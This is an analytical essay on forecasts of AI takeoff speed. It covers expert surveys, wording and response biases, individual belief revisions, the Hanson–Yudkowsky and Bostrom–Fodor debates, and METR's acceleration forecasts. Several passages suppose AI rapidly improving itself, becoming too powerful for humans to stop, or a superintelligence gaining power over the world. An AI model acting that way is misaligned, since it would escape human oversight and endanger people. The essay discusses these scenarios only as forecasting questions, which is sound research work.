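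The questions also describe different events. The argument is only that the loop *could* speed up technology, within five years rather than two, and it doesn't include AI becoming vastly better than humans. Suppose someone thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being correct. If it is, they see a 40% chance that the acceleration comes within two years of HLMI, and if that happens, a 50% chance that AI also becomes vastly better than humans in that time. Assuming the events couldn't happen any other way, they would answer 50% to the first question, 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% to the second and 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% to the third. These answers match the survey medians, so the medians can be consistent with each other.

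Hanson's view is that machine workers could speed up growth without being more intelligent than people. A respondent who shared it would also assign a higher probability to explosive technological progress than to superintelligence.

The 2023 survey also suggests a reason to doubt a fast takeoff. Respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of various inputs. They thought progress would have slowed most with a smaller fall in the cost of computing, and least with less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms. Someone who believes this should expect less from suddenly adding many automated researchers without adding chips, which is close to Erdil and Barnett's objection to a software explosion. But Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because unusually many answered 0% or 100%.

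### What a steady 10% could mean

The median and the other takeoff answers in the table barely changed between surveys, and AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical. This could mean that AI researchers have a settled opinion, but it doesn't show that any individual's opinion stayed the same, because AI Impacts drew a new sample each time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) is more useful for tracking individual opinions because it covers a 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers whose organizers recontacted people who had answered in 2016. However, its main findings are about when AI will reach various milestones, not about takeoff. Forecasting panels also question the same people repeatedly.

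The 10% estimate from 2012–13 makes it less convincing that the answers reflect a settled opinion. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had to imagine AI going from the level of a typical worker in most professions to far above every human in most professions. The AI Impacts question starts with AI that already beats human workers at every task. The distance from there to "vastly better" should be much shorter, so respondents who were estimating that distance should have given a higher probability. Differences between the groups of experts could have offset this by chance, but that seems unlikely.

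A simpler possibility is that many people write 10% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". All the takeoff medians in the AI Impacts table are multiples of ten. If many respondents cluster on 10%, the median can stay there even when other answers change considerably. If everyone who answered above 10% in 2022 had given a far higher number in 2023, the median would have been the same.

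This happens with the survey questions about human extinction. In 2023, respondents answered four differently worded questions about AI causing extinction or something comparably bad. The means were 9%, 14%, 16% and 19%, but three of the medians were 5% and the other was 10%. In its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts treats the similar medians as evidence that the finding is robust. They could equally mean that medians of this kind are insensitive. From 2023 to 2024, the mean answer to one of these questions rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, while the median doubled from 5% to 10%.

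People may also choose 10% because they have no feel for smaller probabilities. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in two formats. Those who saw example odds for other rare events gave answers that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Grace and colleagues think the effect would be smaller for AI researchers, who are presumably more at ease with numbers than the average graduate, but even a much weaker effect would matter for a figure of 10%.

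Respondents may also have given takeoff little thought before being surveyed. The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes and covered topics ranging from folding laundry to human extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey of AI experts, found that many are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. An intelligence explosion is one of the older ideas in AI safety, but researchers can do machine learning work such as building image classifiers without forming an opinion on it.

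In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe. The thinking may not have caused the worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject. It would therefore be risky to assume that more thought would raise estimates.

People who give a question little thought tend to answer in round numbers, which probably explains the steadiness of the 10% figure more than a settled opinion does. Still, respondents weren't answering at random. They gave much higher probabilities for thirty years than for two, and they distinguished explosive technological progress from vastly better AI. The 10% figure is reasonable evidence that most AI researchers find a two-year takeoff unlikely without dismissing it, but poor evidence that the probability they assign is 10% rather than 5% or 20%.

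### How wording changes the answers

The dates respondents gave are the clearest sign that wording matters. AI Impacts asked some people when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans (HLMI), and asked others the same question about every *occupation* (full automation of labour). An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Difference |
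|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through examples may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations. Some may have estimated when firms would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

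Respondents' answers about their own profession make their views on takeoff especially hard to interpret. In 2016, those who had studied in North America expected HLMI in 74 years but the automation of AI research in about 124. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. HLMI would do every task better than humans, including AI research, so AI research can't be automated decades after HLMI. But if respondents imagined that humans would still do AI research after HLMI, they would have had little reason to expect a feedback loop within two years of HLMI.

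The format of the questions also affects the answers. Half of the respondents estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by a fixed year, and the other half estimated the year by which that probability would reach a fixed level. In 2023, the fixed-year group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, and the fixed-probability group gave the same chance within 17 years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

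The takeoff question uses fixed periods of two and thirty years. If this format makes respondents cautious about takeoff, as it does about HLMI, their answers might have implied a faster takeoff had AI Impacts instead asked how long after HLMI the chance of vastly better AI would reach 10%. This is a guess, but a survey could easily test it by asking half the respondents each version of the question.

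Turning the answers about dates into one forecast requires more choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. Pooling the questions about tasks and occupations there gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, while the usual headline forecast gives HLMI alone a 50% chance by 2047. The two-year medians don't need a fitted curve because respondents stated those probabilities directly.

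### Who answers

The share of recipients who completed these surveys fell from 31% in 2012–13 to 21% in 2016, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, although the surveys invited different groups. Low response rates are normal when organizers write to thousands of busy people, and they don't bias the results if the people who reply have similar views to those who don't.

AI Impacts has tried to reduce and measure nonresponse bias in its surveys. The 2016 invitation didn't mention the survey's topic, so that people with strong views about AI's future would be no keener than others to open it. Grace and colleagues then compared about 400 respondents with about 400 people who had not responded, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded to the 2023 survey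 at similar rates. These checks rule out a large bias from the characteristics they measured, but people of the same age and standing may still have been more likely to finish the survey if they found talk of superintelligence plausible.

Who is invited may matter more. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia. Researchers at the leading AI companies see the newest systems first, but AI Impacts said they were probably under-represented in the 2024 survey because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from.

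Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how large that difference is, but a survey with more company researchers would probably have a median above 10%. It wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, because people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to work at a company trying to build AGI.

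### Why two years is not months

Even taken at face value, 10% is only an upper limit on the researchers' probability of a hard takeoff within months, which could be much lower. If the chance of reaching vastly better AI were spread evenly over the two years, it would be about 5% for the first year and 2.6% for the first six months.

The probability may not be spread evenly. Someone who thinks only a runaway feedback loop could produce such a result might put nearly all of their 10% in the first few months, while someone who expects rapid but ordinary progress might put almost none there. AI Impacts has asked about periods of two years and thirty years, and the answers to those questions don't distinguish between these two views.

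If the chance per year were constant after HLMI and the cumulative chance reached 60% at thirty years, the cumulative chance would be about 6% after two years. The two-year median of 10% is only modestly higher. This is a small clue, but the medians look more like a forecast of steady risk over a long period, slightly higher at the start, than a forecast of an explosion. Some individual respondents certainly expect an explosion.

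A larger difficulty is that the two-year period may start too late. In the AI Impacts definition, HLMI must do *every* task better and more cheaply than humans, including physical ones such as wiring a house. AI could become vastly better than humans at science, programming and strategy while robots are still bad at wiring, in which case the hard takeoff would be over before HLMI arrived. A respondent who expected this could give a high probability to a hard takeoff in cognitive abilities and still answer 10%, because becoming vastly better at all professions would also take better robots. That answer would not be an upper limit on the respondent's probability of a hard takeoff.

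Researchers may not agree on whether human-level AI has arrived. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes an online poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, which is a much lower bar than HLMI. Of those who answered, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and 5.9% thought superintelligence did. The poll is small and may not represent the field. Such disagreement can affect takeoff estimates, because a researcher who thinks AGI arrived in 2025 and superintelligence is ten years away has ruled out a hard takeoff, while one who thinks AGI is still to come can expect one.

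## How individual estimates changed after influential books and critiques

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so its results can't show what changes anyone's mind about takeoff. Some people have written about what changed their own minds, in essays, book reviews and lists of personal probabilities. Most describe the change in words, and very few give numbers from both before and after.

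### The arguments they were responding to

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about hard takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and debated it in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might very quickly become superintelligent on its own, which he called going "foom". Hanson expected AI to improve gradually and in many places at once. According to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the exchange as an e-book in 2013.

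The Jane Street audience voted before and after the debate, and Hanson went from five votes behind to one vote ahead. However, a commenter in *Hanson debating Yudkowsky Jun 2011* points out that 20 fewer people voted the second time. If 13 of Yudkowsky's supporters and 7 of Hanson's had stopped voting, the result would have been the same without anyone switching sides. The motion was also about how much of the world the first groups to go through an intelligence explosion would control, so even a clear swing would have provided little evidence about the probability of a takeoff within months.

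Much of the disagreement was about how many separate parts intelligence has. Hanson told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that his main reason for doubting a hard takeoff was that the brain consists of many different modules and a single task may use a lot of them, so improving one module helps only a little. For example, if a task uses 20 modules in sequence and each takes the same time, making one instantaneous speeds up the task by about 5%. Open Philanthropy's staff found it more plausible that a few insights could give an AI a better way of learning, which it could then apply in many areas. The resulting system might be very complicated even if the method that produced it was simple.

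Large language models have since provided some evidence for both sides. One general training method produced systems that write code, translate and solve mathematical problems, which fits poorly with Hanson's view that people would have to improve many modules separately. But the systems improved over years, through many rounds of larger training runs and better algorithms, rather than through one project suddenly leaping ahead.

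Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the fullest case for a fast takeoff. It described several ways progress could speed up when AI is near human level, such as the discovery of one last missing insight.

Christiano argued for gradual progress in a February 2018 essay, which a commenter quotes under *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018). His main point is that a worse version usually comes before any important technology. He considers nuclear weapons the best counterexample, but thinks there were unusually strong reasons to expect a jump there. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, a chain reaction needs a large minimum scale, and the outcome of a war depends heavily on explosive energy. He also warns against reading too much into training runs. A system can go from very poor to very good within days of training, but takeoff depends on how much better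 it is than the previous system. AI Impacts reached a similar conclusion on its page about discontinuities around AGI.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is mainly about what a superintelligence would do once it existed. Its title claim is compatible with a takeoff of two weeks or twenty years. A reader could accept the claim without changing their probability of a takeoff within months, and a critic could still expect a very fast takeoff. Praise and criticism of the book are therefore a poor guide to what people think about takeoff speed.

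### Tomasik's change of mind in 2014

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, gives one of the clearest accounts of revising a view in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. He leaned towards Yudkowsky's view for a long time because he respected Yudkowsky's opinions and hadn't thought closely about the details. In early 2014 a friend objected that human-level minds need a great deal of computing power. The friend expected AI to advance slowly and spread through society instead of staying with one team of developers.

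Tomasik then read more about AI and came to think this was probably right. Almost all past innovations in AI had been tiny steps, and he had found in his own work that the data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. He was also impressed by the writer J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI would have to outpace a world economy of seven billion people to become a superpower by improving itself, so it would do better to specialize and trade like everyone else.

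In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, Tomasik gives a 70% probability to a soft takeoff, in which AI transforms society as a whole through many small developments. That leaves at most 30% for a hard takeoff, in which a single computer or group of computers rapidly becomes superintelligent by itself. The 30% isn't a probability for a takeoff within months, because a six-month takeoff that several companies went through together would fall somewhere between the two. Tomasik also warns that most of the numbers on his list are quick intuitive guesses.

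He gives no number from before 2014, so the size of his change is unknown. If he had previously put the probability of a hard takeoff at 60% (an invented figure), a drop to 30% would mean that his friend's objection and his later reading together had a likelihood ratio of 3.5 against a hard takeoff.

*Superintelligence* appeared after this change and didn't reverse it. A few weeks after writing about the intelligence explosion, Tomasik learned that Bostrom's chapter on the subject contained much of the same material, including the symbols in an equation, but that Bostrom had drawn the opposite conclusion. Tomasik responded to six of Bostrom's arguments, but said that he was playing devil's advocate and that Bostrom might be right, so the replies are probably more one-sided than his beliefs.

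### How well his replies hold up

Tomasik's reply about reading has held up best. Bostrom had suggested that an AI might pass some threshold, become able to understand text and then rapidly absorb the contents of the internet. Tomasik answered that reading ability comes in degrees. An AI that read as well as a six-year-old would come before one that read as well as a ten-year-old, and developers would already have given the weaker reader the internet. They would have a commercial reason to do so as soon as it brought even modest gains.

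Developers trained language models on much of the public web while the models were still far below human level in most respects. An AGI descended from those models would therefore have no large body of unread public text left to learn from. It could still learn from private data or its own experience, but it could not absorb either in an afternoon.

Tomasik's reply to Bostrom about funding is half right. Bostrom thought that funding for hardware could multiply once a system reached human level. Tomasik expected the increase well before then, because companies and armies would not ignore an AI that was almost as intelligent as a human. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into organizations that aim to automate AI research. If human-level AI is still to come, Tomasik was right about the order of events, and money that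 companies have already spent can't produce a sudden jump later.

But Tomasik also argued that even a 50-fold increase in hardware might not matter much, since it would turn one human-level AI into 50. This seems wrong, because a company that could train such a system could probably run thousands of copies, so 50 times the hardware might mean going from 10,000 AI workers to 500,000. The company could also use the hardware to train a better system. Measured in doublings, a 50-fold increase would cover more than 40% of Davidson's 10,000-fold gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AGI.

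Tomasik's reply about self-improvement matters most, because the case for a hard takeoff rests mainly on the idea that AI would speed up its own development. He points out that the world economy and the computer industry also feed on their own progress without exploding. He also asks why progress should speed up when AI reaches the level of its designers. He argues that it is usually easier to improve something much less intelligent than yourself than to improve your equal, so if anything AI should be "exploding" now, while humans are far ahead of it.

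He adds that a feedback loop can start slowly. Suppose human engineers add 10 points a year to an AI that starts at 100, while an AI that improves itself starts at the same level and grows by 5% a year. The self-improving AI would be behind the other for almost 27 years.

The argument about designers shows that the work doesn't suddenly get easier when AI reaches human level. But it doesn't account for how many designers there are or how fast they think, and both could change enormously. Tomasik acknowledges that an AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a human might be worth 10,000 engineers, and that its owners could then copy it. He calls speed and copying perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to human observers.

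He tries to limit the concession by noting, following Hanson, that faster minds might give progress a single boost instead of a permanently higher growth rate. But a single boost could be enough for a takeoff within months, since research running a hundred times as fast would get through fifty years of work in six months. A stronger objection is that a shortage of chips for experiments could make the boost much smaller.

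Tomasik also argues that many groups would have fast digital workers, so no single project would have a unique advantage. This is a reasonable argument against one AI taking over the world, but not against a fast takeoff, because a whole industry could go from human-level AI to superintelligence in six months. Much of his case for a soft takeoff is about how widely AI will spread, and someone could accept nearly all of it and still give a takeoff within months a fairly high probability.

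Tomasik responds to the idea that one missing insight could cause a hard takeoff. He argues that the most important advances in machine learning may have cut error rates by about half, while a hard takeoff seems to need an improvement of many orders of magnitude. Even neural networks developed in stages over decades, though he allows that nuclear weapons may be an exception to this gradual pattern. Like the historical counts of jumps, this evidence supports a low starting probability but can't rule out such an insight.

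Bostrom's final argument is that a project could pull ahead of the world because most researchers aren't working on its system. Tomasik offers the example of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Fifteen people built it in about four years, using tools that millions of others had developed. He doesn't claim that this settles the matter, and he thinks one of the main points on which the two sides disagree is how many more people a much larger leap would take.

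### The charge of circularity

Other readers of *Superintelligence* thought Bostrom hadn't given enough evidence about the speed of takeoff. The blogger Peter McCluskey, in a 2014 *Book review*, called this part of the book "disappointingly philosophical". He wanted Bostrom to check his conclusions against what people know about how intelligence evolved and how software improves, and thought Bostrom had largely failed to do so. McCluskey also considered Bostrom's probability that AI would overtake humanity as a whole within days of reaching human level vague and much too high.

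McCluskey gave no probability, so it is unclear whether he would have accepted 5% or even 1%. The event he described is much narrower than what most forecasters mean by a hard takeoff. One could agree with him about a takeoff within days and still think one within six months was quite likely. He said the question mattered to him because takeoff speed was almost the only reason he disagreed with Bostrom about how likely a single winner was.

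James Fodor went further in 2018. He agrees that people will probably build a superintelligence eventually, even if it takes a century, but he argues in *Critique of Superintelligence* that Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff, meaning one that takes days or even hours, are circular. He thinks each of Bostrom's scenarios is plausible only to someone who already assumes that takeoff, or some key part of it, will be fast.

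| Bostrom's suggestion | Fodor's objection |
|---|---|
| One part of an AI improves quickly but adds nothing to the whole until it passes a threshold | Bostrom gives no reason to expect that part to improve within days |
| All human intelligence falls within a narrow band of the possible range, so AI could cross it quickly | A short distance can still take a long time to cross |
| A new AI could rapidly absorb existing data | The slow step is working out how to build each new version |
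| A new AI could rapidly move to more hardware | Developers of a promising AI would already be using nearly all the hardware they could get |
| One last insight could take AI from below human level to far above it | Human intelligence is too complex for that, and AI research has advanced slowly and steadily |

"Circular" is too strong a word for most of this. An argument is circular if its conclusion is one of its premises, and Bostrom's threshold argument doesn't have that form. One part of an AI could double in quality every month for two years without making any difference to the whole. Once that part passed the threshold, the whole system would start to double every month, so it would suddenly improve much faster even though no part had sped up.

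Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely the situation is. If there were a 10% chance that AI had a hidden part like this, and a 50% chance of a fast takeoff if it did, the argument would add five percentage points to the probability of a fast takeoff. Fodor's first objection doesn't show that this figure is zero. His objections about hardware and about a last insight are stronger, because they give reasons to think the situation won't arise. Companies have since behaved much as he expected, competing for chips long before reaching AGI.

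Fodor's case also depends a lot on his time limit. In the imaginary example, the system would take almost seven months to improve a hundredfold. That is far too slow for his definition of a fast takeoff but fast enough to count as a hard takeoff within months.

One commenter objected to Fodor's second point, saying that any meaningful measure of distance in intelligence should have some relation to the time needed to cover it. The argument about the narrow human range also depends on how fast AI improves, which Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, addresses in *My AI Opinions* (2026). In many fields, AI went from worse than a child to expert level within a few years. Alexander thinks the distance from an expert to beyond the greatest geniuses is smaller, so AI should cover it in less time. In chess and Go, AI took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to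 beating everyone.

Because the speed in this version comes from observation, the argument is no longer circular. But it points to a transition lasting years, and Alexander relies on AI improving itself to explain how the transition could be shorter.

Fodor also gives his own reasons to expect a slow takeoff. Until AI reaches human level, he argues, only human-level minds can work on it, and science at that level doesn't produce such large advances in days. This is a good argument against a leap from clearly below human level to far above it. It is weaker against a takeoff that *starts* at human level, when many fast AI researchers may be available. He also argues that extra hardware might not help, because developers can't always divide an algorithm among many processors. That argument now looks weak, because companies routinely spread the training of one model over thousands of chips. His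 points about laboratories, factories and permits concern what happens after takeoff, specifically how soon a superintelligence could gain power over the world.

### Anthis's dated log

The researcher Jacy Anthis has published his probabilities on big questions since December 2021, with a log of every change. *My Answers to the Big Questions* (2021), last updated in March 2026, comes closest to giving a probability of fast takeoff before and after a revision, which most of these writers leave out. Anthis defines AGI as a single AI at least as smart as the average human on every measure, including physical movement, and superintelligence as an AGI at least ten times smarter than the average human, though he admits that "times" is vague here.

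On 10 March 2026, Anthis lowered his probability for a claim about takeoff from 77% to 67%. In the log, the claim is that *at least* a year will pass between AGI and superintelligence. In the main table, which still shows 77%, it is the opposite, that *less than* a year will pass.

| Correct wording | Probability of less than a year, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "At least a year", as in the log | 23% | 33% |
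| "Less than a year", as in the table | 77% | 67% |

His explanation seems to fit the table better. He writes that people are now more likely to build AGI from weaker algorithms and more computing power. The first AGI might then need more than 1% of humanity's computing power just to think at human speed. Such a system would be hard to copy or speed up, which should lower the probability that superintelligence follows in less than a year.

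Another of his answers, a 70% chance that takeoff will be slower than the midpoint of the 2021 debates between "soft" and "hard" takeoff, fits the log better. It may seem a little surprising given his 77% chance of a gap of under a year, but the two can be consistent. His definition of AGI requires it to match the average person at everything, so it might be far ahead in most fields by the time it qualifies. Superintelligence could then follow within a year even if AI had improved gradually.

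The old figure in the table is probably an oversight, because the table also still has the old figure for another estimate Anthis changed that day. In the log, he lowered his probability that AGI will need at least two major advances beyond the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from 62% to 55%.

The record therefore shows how much he changed his mind but not in which direction. With either wording, the change corresponds to a modest likelihood ratio of about 1.6. His median forecast for when AGI will arrive changed far more, from 2062 to 2055 in April 2022, to 2048 in February 2023, to 2036 in November 2024 and to 2032 in March 2026. AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys also changed their estimates of the date substantially but changed their estimates of the speed little or not at all.

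All four changes moved the date earlier. In November 2024 Anthis wrote that he was deliberately overdoing the revision because he had kept moving in that direction. In an essay on AI risk more generally, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it a misconception that Bayesians should never be able to predict the direction in which their beliefs will change. For example, someone who gives a hard takeoff 10% might see a 90% chance that their estimate will fall to 5% and a 10% chance that it will rise to 55%. The probability-weighted average of those future estimates is still 10%, even though a fall is much more likely.

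If someone whose current estimate is 10% thought the next impressive AI system would more likely than not push them to 20% or higher, the average of their expected future estimates would be above 10%, so they should raise their estimate now.

### A list that didn't change and forecasts about dates

Alexander published his list because someone had misinterpreted his beliefs. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Unlike most people who publish such lists, he separates these dates from several estimates of what happens afterwards.

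| Step after AGI | 25% chance in less than | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI that could advance technology by a century in one year, given laboratories and factories | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

His closest estimate to a probability of a hard takeoff is the 25% he gives to AI surpassing the top geniuses within a year. This doesn't require a single superintelligence, since different AIs may excel in different fields. He also gives a 25% chance that the transition to a much stronger end point, where AI advances technology by a century in a year, takes less than two years. His probability that this transition takes less than one year must therefore be 25% or lower.

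Alexander appears to think the first year after AGI has a higher chance than each of the next three. He gives 25% to the first year and another 25 percentage points to the next three combined, which works out to about 13% for each of those years if it hasn't happened yet. This makes sense if self-improvement either takes off soon after AGI or runs into obstacles. He calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his understanding, and thinks it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

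His figures assume no nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. He puts the chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful for humans to stop at 40%. If that chance didn't depend on how fast takeoff would otherwise be, and a pause always prevented a transition of under a year, the 25% would fall to 15%.

Alexander says he has not changed his mind since *AI 2027*. He said at the time that there was only about a 20% chance of things going as fast as in the scenario. Readers who took the scenario for his forecast would have wrongly thought that he revised it heavily in 2026.

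In May 2026, Clark gave a probability of over 60% that AI research without human involvement will happen by the end of 2028, meaning that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor. This is not a prediction of a hard takeoff, though it may look like one. He gives 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He says he came to this view reluctantly, after looking at public data on what AI systems can do.

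These numbers are estimates of when a feedback loop could start, not how fast it would run. Clark doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he argues that it may not need to, because most AI research consists of scaling systems up, finding what breaks and fixing it. He also expects uncreative AI to advance itself more slowly than AI with original insights would. His view therefore allows for full automation in 2028 followed by a fairly gradual takeoff. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further", but he doesn't estimate by how much.

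The AI Futures Project reported in 2026 that its forecasts had changed again. Over three months, Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his forecast by a similar amount.

### New arguments, new facts and deference

How much weight a person's revised probability should carry with others depends on why they revised it. Tomasik changed his mind mainly because of arguments. A book or conversation can legitimately change someone's mind without reporting any new observation, by pointing out something they had overlooked. But a skilled author could probably write a persuasive book on either side. A reader who starts at 10% and finds Bostrom's case persuasive enough to triple the odds would move to 25%. If they then found Fodor's critique equally persuasive in the other direction, they would return to 10%. A reader who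 stopped after Bostrom's book would stay at 25% because of what they happened to read.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's revision between April and December 2025 was also based largely on argument, and came mostly from better modelling. The share of simulated takeoffs lasting about a year or less, starting from the superhuman coder, fell from half to 38%. This is a clearer before-and-after comparison than Anthis's log gives, though the two figures come from different models.

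Observations have mostly changed the estimated dates. Anthis cites the money going into AI and the lack of a large-scale slowdown in its development. His only recorded change on takeoff speed follows from his change in dates, so the observations affected it only indirectly.

Investment in AI and its economic effects could be more direct evidence about takeoff speed. Christiano's gradual view implied that both would be large well before AGI, while a small, obscure project could pull ahead suddenly without either. If the investment of recent years was twice as likely under the gradual view as under a hard takeoff, someone who gave a hard takeoff a 30% probability should have lowered that to about 18%. But the investment may also have brought AGI closer, and in some models earlier AGI leads to a faster takeoff. The net effect isn't obvious, which may be one reason so few people report one.

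Estimates can reflect deference to other people, which is easy to miss. Tomasik's original belief in a hard takeoff came largely from his respect for Yudkowsky. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines. He sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones because he tends to agree with Lifland in conversation, can't fully follow the argument that a shortage of computing power wouldn't slow progress, and has what he calls "cowardly" reasons for staying closer to outside opinion. If Alexander's 25% for a transition within a year partly reflects the same deference, it adds little independent evidence to Lifland's 30%.

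Deferring to other people's estimates can be sensible, especially for someone who knows less than they do, but a published number doesn't show how much of it comes from deference. Issa Rice's *Summary of my beliefs*, a version of Tomasik's list, has one column for the author's own view and another for the probability after taking other people's views into account. Both columns are empty, but forecasters who used this format would show how much deference had changed their estimates.

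### Who publishes a change of mind

People who publish revisions tend to do so habitually. Anthis tries to update his list whenever a probability changes, and the AI Futures Project tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter. Pablo Stafforini's *My beliefs, updated* revises a list from 2015 and adds a column for how resilient each belief is to further thought. These writers also influence one another. Tomasik's list inspired those by Stafforini and Anthis, and Alexander worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and Lifland. Their revisions therefore aren't a random sample of informed opinion.

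The leading figures in the debates have changed their public positions much less. Near the end of the 2008 exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky wrote posts titled "True Sources of Disagreement" and "The Mechanics of Disagreement", and Hanson wrote one titled "What Core Argument?". Hanson was still defending his position in 2014 and 2016. The two may have changed little because each had already considered the other's arguments, or because it is harder to abandon a position one is known for. Hanson's own explanation for the lasting disagreement is that people immersed in technology and computer science develop intuitions that make a hard takeoff seem likely, while economists learn that feedback loops in their models rarely run away in practice.

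Published accounts probably exaggerate how often books change people's minds, because readers whose estimates didn't change have little reason to write about it. Alexander's "no" is on record only because he was correcting a misunderstanding.

An estimate can also stay the same when the views behind it change. Alexander had long put the probability of AI catastrophe at 20%. After concluding that a pause on AI research had a 40% chance of happening, he thought he perhaps ought to lower his catastrophe estimate. He kept it at 20%, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger. He also admitted that he might be too attached to a number that doesn't sound too high or too low.

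## Forecasting panels and experiments in persuasion

Forecasting panels avoid some weaknesses of one-off surveys and personal lists. The organizers recruit particular people, word most questions precisely enough to score the answers later, and collect written reasons. They may also show participants each other's arguments or ask them the same question again months later. When the same people answer twice, unlike in the AI Impacts surveys, a change in the results means some of them changed their minds.

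Panellists also tend to spend longer on their answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations who answer a survey every month. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 12 minutes for the 2016 AI Impacts survey.

The panel belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The institute usually compares experts with superforecasters. Most of these superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, and the rest did well on the website Good Judgment Open. Their records come mainly from short-term geopolitical questions, so their skill may not carry over to an event as unusual as a hard takeoff.

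### METR's forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the institute published a pilot survey in which 8 people with experience in AI forecasting or research and 10 superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

METR defined progress as growth in effective compute, which counts both additional computation and better algorithms. The event would occur if effective compute grew in some two-year period by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Because no single test can compare systems of very different ability, the definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts who judge each system's value.

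The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that the supply of computing power was unlikely to accelerate sharply, and that the fastest acceleration would probably come from improvements developers make after a model's main training.

A threefold acceleration could still fall short of a hard takeoff. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, a round number used for simplicity, a threefold acceleration would mean growing a thousandfold a year. Davidson guesses that the stretch before AGI takes a 10,000-fold increase. If getting from AGI to superintelligence takes the same increase, the transition would last 16 months at that speed.

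A hard takeoff before 2029 would probably involve at least this much acceleration, unless superintelligence is only a small step beyond AGI. The two medians are therefore rough upper limits on the probability of a hard takeoff by then. But a forecaster could answer 8% mainly because they doubt that AI will be able to do research by 2029, so the medians are a much poorer guide to the probability of a hard takeoff if AGI arrives.

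METR partly separated these questions by asking participants to suppose that AI had reached various milestones.

| Supposed milestone | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI outperforms humans on the day-long research tasks in METR's test RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
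| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |

Many participants already expected AI to master RE-Bench by 2027, so seeing it happen would tell them little. One called it "very likely" that AI would match the best humans' scores. Another gave it at least a 50% chance but thought developers would train for the test, perhaps without producing skills that carry over to other work. A third thought the test left out novelty and open-ended planning, which matter more for accelerating research.

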